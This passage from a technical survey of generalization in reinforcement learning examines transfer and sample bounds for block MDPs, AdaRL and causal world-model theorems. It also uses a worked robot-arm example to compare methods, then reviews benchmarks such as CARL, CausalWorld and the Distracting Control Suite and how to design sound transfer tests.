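$$\varepsilon_R + \gamma\big(\varepsilon_T + \varepsilon_\theta + \|\theta_i - \theta_j\|_1\big)\frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

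The error term $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest difference in reward between observations that share an encoding, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the largest difference in the probabilities of their next encodings. $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the error in the estimated hidden parameter, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Without the last term in the brackets, the formula is the value bound for a single environment.

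The formula appears to lack a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose an encoder merges two observations, one followed by a reward of 0.2 at every step and the other by a reward of 0. With a discount of 0.9, their values are 2 and 0, so any value they share must be wrong by at least 1 for one of them, but the published bound is only 0.2. Dividing the bound by $1-\gamma$ raises it to 2, which is consistent with the example.

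The correction makes the bound much larger over long horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a parameter difference of 0.01 adds 0.495 to the published bound and 49.5 to the corrected one.

The proof is also weak because it needs to limit the difference between two sets of probabilities, but the paper defines the distance between hidden parameters through the Wasserstein distance, which can be small even when that difference is large. For example, if slightly stronger gravity moves a perfectly predictable next state by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01, but the two distributions don't overlap, so the difference between their probabilities is 2, the maximum.

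The appendix contains a simpler transfer bound for agents that observe the true state:

$$|V^\pi_{\theta_i} - V^\pi_{\theta_j}| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|\theta_i - \theta_j\|_1$$

It limits how much the value of one policy changes between two environments. At a discount of 0.99, a parameter difference of 0.01 changes the value by at most 0.99. A policy that is optimal in the source environment is then at most 1.98 below the optimal value in the target, by the same worst-case argument as for MISA.

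These small numbers depend on an unstated assumption that the value changes by no more than 1 when the state moves by 1. When Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between the two environments' optimal values, they allow a rate of change of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which raises the bound to 99. In cart-pole, the value can change steeply at the angle where the episode ends, because a pole just inside that angle may still be recoverable, while one just outside earns no future reward.

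### Total samples or number of environments?

Both papers claim that their methods need a certain total number of samples, regardless of how many source environments the samples come from. If this is right, 100,000 samples from 2 environments are as good as 1,000 samples from each of 100 environments.

The MISA paper argues for this claim but doesn't prove it as a theorem. Zhang and colleagues treat learning the rewards and dynamics as a regression problem on the combined data. Known bounds for neural networks shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ can be the total number of samples. The samples can be pooled because the block MDP assumption gives every environment the same latent dynamics and rewards, so a transition from any of them provides information about the same functions.

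But the number of environments matters for the encoder. A million images with two wall colours may be enough to learn how the cart moves, but they don't determine how the encoder will respond to a third colour. The value bound requires a limit on the encoder's largest error on any observation, while regression bounds of this kind only limit the average error on data like the training data.

The hidden-parameter paper does have a theorem. It adds this term to the value bound:

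$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n_\phi}\ln\frac{2\,|\phi(X)|\,|A|}{\delta}}$$

Here $|\phi(X)|$ is the number of abstract states, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The sample size $n_\phi$ is the total number of times the agents tried the rarest combination of abstract state and action across all source environments.

For example, an abstract model might have 1,000 states and two actions, with a discount of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a failure probability of 0.05. Reducing this term to 1, a tenth of the largest possible value, then requires about 56,000 visits to the rarest state-action combination. With 2,000 combinations, that means at least 113 million transitions. Merging more states lowers this total because it leaves fewer combinations to visit.

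The theorem assumes independent samples, which Zhang and colleagues note is usually false for consecutive steps of an episode. Pooling the counts also requires the samples to be interchangeable, but the dynamics differ with the hidden parameter. For example, averaging movements observed under different gravities gives a poor estimate of the movement under each one, however many samples there are. A model that takes the hidden parameter as an input can correct for this, but the proof doesn't account for the error in that correction.

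### An average over environments

AdaRL's bound makes the number of environments explicit. It belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, which bounds the expected error of a learned distribution over models. Let $Q$ be AdaRL's learned distribution over the relevant change factors and $P$ a distribution chosen before seeing the data. With $m$ samples from each of $n$ source environments, Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

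$$\text{er}(Q) \le \widehat{\text{er}}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2nm}{\delta}}{2(m-1)}} + \sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}}$$

The left side is the expected error in a new environment, and $\widehat{\text{er}}$ is the average training error. The first square root shrinks with more samples per environment, and the second shrinks only with more environments. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far training has moved $Q$ from $P$.

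With five source environments, a divergence of 2 and a failure probability of 0.05, the environment term is about 0.96. If the training error is 0 and each environment has 10,000 samples, the full bound is 0.98, and unlimited samples would only lower it to 0.96. Even with a divergence of 0, the environment term would be 0.81. The theorem uses a loss between 0 and 1, so the error could never exceed 1 anyway. AdaRL's gravity experiments used five source environments, so this bound can't explain their success.

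With 100 source environments, the environment term falls to about 0.23. If the training error is 0.05 and each environment supplies 10,000 samples, the total is about 0.31, which is a real but loose restriction. Reducing the environment term to 0.1 would require about 600 environments.

Isolating a few change factors helps here because the divergences of independent factors add up. With 100 environments, one factor with a divergence of 2 gives the 0.23 above, while ten such factors give 0.38.

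The bound applies only if all environments, including the target, are independent draws from the same distribution. AdaRL's extrapolation tests, such as the one at a gravity of 55 m/s², don't meet this condition. The bound also limits only the average error, so a policy could fail completely in one environment out of 20 and still have a low expected error.

The theorem also defines loss as the distance between a state's estimated and optimal values, but the relevant quantity for an agent is the return it loses. The theorem's training data pair each state with its optimal value, whereas AdaRL has to estimate values from rewards.

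### A correct graph does not bound the return

The structural theorems for MISA, CDL and AdaRL do not guarantee anything about an agent's return. A graph shows which variables influence which, but an agent also needs to know how strong each influence is at the values it will encounter in the target environment.

Suppose air resistance slows a cart at a rate equal to the square of its speed, and the source data cover speeds from 0 to 1. The best straight-line fit is the speed minus one sixth, which is off by at most about 0.17 in that range. At a speed of 5, it predicts a rate of 4.83, but the true rate is 25. The causal graph, with one arrow from the old speed to the new one, is correct both inside and outside the source range.

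A correct causal graph helps when familiar values appear in new combinations. If the next values of the variables are independent given the current state and action, the error in the predicted distribution of the whole next state is at most the sum of the errors in the distributions predicted for each variable.

These errors still grow over an episode. Take four variables, each with an error of 0.001 in its predicted probabilities, summed over all outcomes. The total error per step is then at most 0.004. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the value error for a given policy is at most

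$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.004}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 19.8$$

out of a possible 100. The guarantee holds only if the errors stay this small wherever the policy goes in the target environment, and the graph cannot ensure that.

### When similar environments are still hard

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that similarity between environments is not enough to guarantee efficient generalization. Even when environments have very similar transitions and rewards and share an optimal policy, in the worst case no algorithm can use a feasible number of samples to find a policy that works across them.

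This lower bound holds even if an agent could efficiently solve each environment separately with a simple linear policy. It also holds if the agent can use a simulator to sample from any state and action, so exploration is not the only obstacle. The same bound applies to learning a representation for use across environments. Malik and colleagues also give a stronger similarity condition under which efficient generalization is possible.

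This result rules out a general theorem that similar environments with a common solution are always easy to generalize across. Any efficient method has to rely on further structure, such as identical latent dynamics or changes confined to a few known mechanisms. Typical problems may still be tractable, since a worst-case proof needs only one difficult family of environments. The result is also consistent with the transfer bounds above, in which small differences in dynamics can add up to large differences in value over a long horizon.

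### What robust agents must have learned

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision, and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The agent knows which shift has occurred and chooses a policy for it. Its regret is the gap between its expected reward and the best possible expected reward. If its regret is low under a large set of shifts, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the reward. The reconstruction is exact if the regret is zero.

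A small example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. An agent earns 1 if it carries an umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. It normally rains with probability 0.2. Now let someone intervene to make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. An optimal agent switches to carrying the umbrella when the total probability of rain passes one half:

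$$q + (1-q) \times 0.2 = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.375$$

An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.375 can calculate that the original probability of rain was 0.2. If the agent's regret may be as high as 0.05, it could switch anywhere between about 0.34 and 0.41, so the observer can only narrow the probability of rain to between about 0.16 and 0.24.

The theorem requires the shifts to include interventions on the individual variables and random mixtures of those interventions. Some shifts must also change which decision is best, because an agent that can always make the same choice has nothing to learn. The theorem excludes a negligible set of special cases, such as those where influences cancel exactly.

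Most importantly for reinforcement learning, the agent's decision must not influence the variables that determine its reward. Diagnosing a patient from test results can meet this condition, but balancing a pole on a cart cannot, because every push changes the cart's future states.

The agent in the theorem could be an ordinary neural network with no explicit causal graph. "Learned" means only that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices under many shifts. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that handles only one narrow kind of shift. For example, a cart-pole agent that ignores the colour of the wall may not have learned how gravity affects the pole. The theorem also assumes low regret, so it doesn't provide a method for achieving it.

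*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to agents whose actions do change the environment. The result applies to an agent that can reach a wide range of multi-step goals in a fully observed Markov environment. An observer can recover approximate transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, and the recovered model must be more accurate if the agent succeeds more often or handles longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned such a model.

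This later theorem covers different goals within one environment, so it doesn't show that the agent would cope with altered dynamics. The recovered model gives the probability of each next state after each action, as a dense dynamics model also does, but it doesn't necessarily show which variables cause which.

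## How should one choose an approach and test it?

Choosing a method starts with identifying what will change between the source and target environments. The table lists the questions in the order to ask them, because an early answer can rule out a method that would seem suitable based on a later one.

| Question | Answer | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| What shifts? | Only appearance | Bisimulation or self-prediction |
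| | Physical properties | Change factors |
| | Familiar values in new combinations | Causal dynamics model |
| Are there target data before the agent acts? | Yes | Change factors fitted in advance |
| | No | A policy with memory, or a factor estimated while acting |
| Does the agent get state variables? | Yes | Causal dynamics model or invariant causal prediction |
| | No, only images | Bisimulation, or change factors with a learned encoder |
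| Will the reward change? | Yes | A causal model that keeps all controllable variables |
| | No | Bisimulation, or only the reward's causal ancestors |
| Do the data have environment labels? | Yes | Change factors or invariant prediction |
| | No | Bisimulation, or labels inferred from the data |

The first step is to identify the kind of shift, because it determines whether the agent should ignore a difference between environments or respond to it. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proves that if two environments share no optimal policy, they have a common state where the best actions differ. A policy that is given only the state must then choose a suboptimal action in at least one of them, so the agent has to adapt. If the best actions are the same in both environments, the agent can ignore the difference.

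### A robot arm with a heavier load and new lighting

Suppose a robot arm learns to lift loads onto a shelf, using a camera and joint sensors. It trains with loads of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 kg, each under bright and dim white light, which makes six source environments. It then has to lift 2.5 kg under yellow light.

If we ignore the arm's own weight, holding a load $m$ at a horizontal distance $r$ from the joint takes a torque (turning force) of $\tau = mgr$. At a full reach of 0.5 m, this torque is about 2.5, 4.9 and 7.4 newton metres for the training loads and 12.3 for the new load.

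| Approach | Load | Lighting | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled policy without memory | Applies a compromise torque | Learns whatever worked under two lights | Too little torque |
| Causal dynamics model | Keeps it as a cause of joint velocity, if measured | Drops it | Wrong strength of the effect above 1.5 kg |
| Bisimulation | Keeps it only if recent observations reveal it | Ignores it | An encoder that has never processed yellow images |
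| Change factors | Estimates it and informs the policy | Estimates it to interpret images | No target sample, or a factor value outside the training range |

An environment classifier, as in MISA or DARL, needs labels that separate only what the encoder should ignore, which here is the lighting. If each of the six source environments had its own label, training would push the encoder to remove evidence of the load as well as the lighting. Labeling them only as bright or dim would target just the lighting, provided every load appears under both lights. If the 1.5 kg load appeared only in dim light, brightness would predict the load, and the agent might misjudge the load under yellow light.

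The lift itself can reveal the load. Suppose the arm applies 7.36 newton metres at full reach, which is right for 1.5 kg. With 2.5 kg, it starts to sink with an angular acceleration $\dot\omega$ of $-7.85$ radians per second squared, so

$$m = \frac{\tau}{r\,(g + r\dot\omega)} = \frac{7.36}{0.5 \times (9.81 - 3.92)} \approx 2.5 \text{ kg}$$

After a tenth of a second, the arm has sunk by only about 2 degrees, so it can often correct the error in time.

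A correct estimate may still not be enough. If the motor delivers at most 10 newton metres, the arm can hold 2.5 kg only within 0.41 m of the joint, so it has to bend. None of the training loads required bending, so a policy network may stretch the arm out even when it receives the correct estimate. A planner that searches for actions with an accurate dynamics model could find the bent posture, because the same equation holds for every load.

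### Combining invariant features with adaptation

The arm should ignore the lighting and adapt to the load, which calls for a hybrid. One way to build it takes four steps:

1. Train an encoder to give the same output for the same scene under different lights, using bisimulation or lighting labels.
2. Train a dynamics model on the encodings and joint readings, with one change factor for the load.
3. Train a policy that receives the encoding and the factor.
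4. In the target environment, leave all networks fixed and update only the factor.

The hidden-parameter block MDP already pairs an encoder with such a factor, but Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues varied only one physical property at a time. AdaRL would estimate a factor for the lighting as well.

An error in one part of a hybrid can cause an error in the other. If yellow light distorted the encoding so that the arm seemed to accelerate downward at 5 radians per second squared instead of 7.85, the formula above would give a load of 2.0 kg. Joint sensors don't depend on the light, so the load estimate should rely on them where possible.

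Adaptation can also target the visual input. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) adds a network that processes the camera images for an existing robot policy. In a dim room with added image noise, the policy moved a cube to a box in 0 of 20 trials without the network and 18 of 20 with it. It placed a cup on a coaster in 0 of 20 trials without the network and 15 of 20 with it. Under clean conditions, the policy succeeded every time with or without the network. Such a network might correct the arm's camera images under yellow light, but the policy would still apply the wrong torque to a heavier load.

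### When the data have no environment labels

Robot logs often mix sessions without recording the load or the lighting. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, infer the labels from prediction errors. Their method, DynaInfer, trains $M$ models that share a common part $\theta$, while each has its own part $\phi_e$. It alternates between two steps:

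1. Assign each recorded trajectory to the model that predicts it with the smallest error.
2. Retrain the models on their assigned trajectories.

This resembles k-means clustering, with a model in place of each cluster's centre. Liu and colleagues prove that the training loss never rises from one round to the next if each retraining finds the best fit. The process can still end with a grouping that is not the best.

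Tests of DynaInfer used simulated predator and prey populations, chemical reactions and fluid flow. The table shows the mean squared test error, in units of $10^{-5}$, when the labels were fed into LEADS, an earlier method for learning from several environments.

| Labels | Populations | Chemical reactions | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for all data | 7,410 | 960 | 6,710 |
| Random labels | 7,380 | 936 | 6,580 |
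| A separate label for each trajectory | 49.1 | 165 | 4,110 |
| Inferred labels | 7.9 | 4.1 | 705 |
| True labels | 7.0 | 13.4 | 655 |

Random labels were barely better than none, because they give every group the same mixture of dynamics and so leave no differences for the environment-specific parts to learn. Inferred labels came close to the true ones or beat them here, but with another base method, the error on the population data was almost six times as high with inferred labels as with true ones. Accuracy tended to peak when $M$ matched the true number of environments, and setting $M$ too high did little harm.

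In these tests, no agent chose actions, and each trajectory followed a single set of dynamics throughout. In the arm example, the result would also depend on what the models predict. Models of joint motion would tend to group the data by load rather than lighting, while models of camera images might group it by lighting, because brightness affects every pixel.

Wrong environment labels harm each method differently. If the 0.5 and 1.5 kg data share a label, a change-factor model has to describe both with a single value, perhaps one corresponding to about 1 kg. With random labels, invariant risk minimization becomes pooled training and can keep a spurious variable, while invariant causal prediction (ICP) returns no predictors because the empty set also looks stable.

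Inferring labels from prediction errors can break ICP, even if the groups look sensible. In the earlier lamp example, the noise in the pole's next angle has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose a procedure splits the data by whether the angle was above or below the true model's prediction. The average errors in the two groups are then about $+0.4$ and $-0.4$, so ICP rejects the true causes. The labels for ICP have to come from something other than the outcome, such as the date or the machine.

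### Benchmarks that vary chosen factors

CARL is a library that lets researchers set the physical context of familiar tasks and decide whether the agent sees it. Benjamins and colleagues count 145 adjustable features, of which 99% affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. In one test, they trained an agent on a standard pendulum and then multiplied one feature at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the range of starting angles did little harm, but the agent was sensitive to changes in gravity, the pendulum's length and the simulator's time step.

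They also trained one cart-pole agent on 64 pole lengths and compared it with 64 specialists, each trained on one length. The general agent finished around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists. Adding the context to the observation helped a simulated walker when the viscosity of its surroundings varied, but did not meaningfully change average performance on the pendulum.

CARL is therefore well suited to testing change factors. Giving an agent the true context shows how much a perfect estimate would help. Most of the tasks use state variables instead of images, so they cannot test whether an encoder ignores a new background. The library's first paper, *CARL* (2021), found that agents did well in new contexts from the training distribution but failed outside it.

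For manipulation, *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) simulates a three-fingered robot that builds shapes from blocks. Researchers can change masses, sizes, colours, friction and goals separately. Most of these variables have two ranges that meet only at the boundary. Block mass, for example, is 15 to 45 grams in range A and 45 to 100 grams in range B. An agent can train entirely in A and then be tested in B on mass alone, colour alone or everything at once. This closely matches the arm example.

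Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents with three standard algorithms. In the block-pushing task, agents trained with varied goals coped with new goals, while agents trained with a fixed goal did not. When every variable changed at once, agents hardly learned to push even after 100 million steps. None of the agents learned to stack two blocks. If an agent cannot do the training task, its failure in range B gives no information about transfer. Four years later, *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) found no earlier work that had used the benchmark mainly to study transfer and training curricula.

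*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changes the background, colours and camera position in DeepMind Control tasks, separately or together, while keeping the physics fixed. With mild moving distractions, one method kept 80% of its score when only the camera moved, 97% when only the colours changed and 87% when only the background changed. With all three changes together, it kept only 42%, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the effects were independent.

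*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports recent results on this suite. Its method, VIBES, trains an encoder to predict the reward and its own next encoding. A second network predicts that encoding from the full history. If the second network predicts it more accurately, the encoder has dropped something useful. Fixed noise limits how much the encoding can hold. The scores are averages over five seeds and six tasks with unseen background videos.

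| Method | Average return (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 (±29) |
| VIBES without the second network | 606 (±27) |
| HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation method | 599 (±58) |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 (±49) |
| DreamerV3 | 277 (±10) |
| DBC | 68 (±12) |

The version without the second network relies on reward prediction, self-prediction and limited capacity, yet it did about as well as HRSSM. This fits the 2025 finding that self-prediction explains much of the success of bisimulation methods. The theorems in the VIBES paper also do not imply that the encoder drops distractions, since an encoder that kept the entire history would satisfy them too. Freed and colleagues attribute the loss of distractions to the limited capacity.

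An agent can also earn a high return without an invariant encoder. In a robot cube-lifting task with 88 possible indoor backgrounds, Freed and colleagues found the nearest neighbours of each image's encoding. With DreamerV3, 41% of these neighbours had the same background as the original image, compared with 8% for VIBES. DreamerV3 still lifted the cube about as well as VIBES, though it used three times as many parameters.

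Since the suite never alters the physics, none of these scores would predict how well the arm works with a heavier load. Some newer test environments cover both kinds of change. For example, da Costa Cunha and colleagues include cart-pole with spurious variables under three versions of the physics. Their method closes at least 99.8% of the performance gap there, but it is built to ignore the spurious variables, so the result does not show that an agent could identify them.

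### What a sound test includes

A single score under a new load and new lighting would not reveal which of the two caused a failure. The arm needs separate tests:

| Test | Load | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 1.25 kg | Bright |
| Extrapolation | 2.5 kg | Bright |
| Appearance only | 1.0 kg | Yellow |
| Both changes | 2.5 kg | Yellow |
| New combination | 1.5 kg, never trained in dim light | Dim |

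The last row requires a separate training run that leaves out one of the six source environments. Benjamins and colleagues ran a similar test on cart-pole, and neither the agent that saw the context nor the one that didn't handled new combinations reliably. The joint test is also necessary because the effects of changes can compound, as distractions do in the Distracting Control Suite, or partly cancel, as Benjamins and colleagues suspect happens with gravity and pole length.

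Tests can further separate visual changes by type. *VIGOR* (2026) tests seven types of distraction separately on DeepMind Control, each at two levels of difficulty. *StarWM* (2026) compares a background video played in order with one that shows a random frame at every step. Both backgrounds are cluttered, but only the first is predictable, so the comparison shows whether a method copes with predictable motion.

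A new method's score is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of two reference agents, a pooled agent and an oracle. If the pooled agent lifts the load in 40% of trials, the new method in 55% and the oracle in 60%, the method has closed three quarters of the gap between the two reference agents. If the oracle also fails, the task may be impossible with that motor. Testing a third agent that receives the true load shows whether a failure comes from a poor estimate of the load or from a policy that cannot use a good estimate.

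Every method should get the same amount of target data, measured in time steps. If one method uses 50 lifts to estimate the load, the pooled agent should be able to fine-tune on 50 lifts too. Target data used to choose settings or to decide when to stop training also count toward the total.

To test whether a causal graph helps, researchers can replace it with a full graph and with a deliberately wrong one while keeping the rest of the method unchanged. For bisimulation, they can remove the metric loss but keep self-prediction, reward prediction and normalization.

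The number of training runs needed depends on how much they vary. If scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true difference between two methods is $\delta$, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level takes roughly

$$n \approx 16\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$$

runs per method. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a 30-point difference takes about 7 runs, but a 10-point difference takes 64. More test episodes do not replace more training runs. Ahmed and colleagues evaluated each agent on 200 episodes per test, but each average still rests on five independently trained agents.
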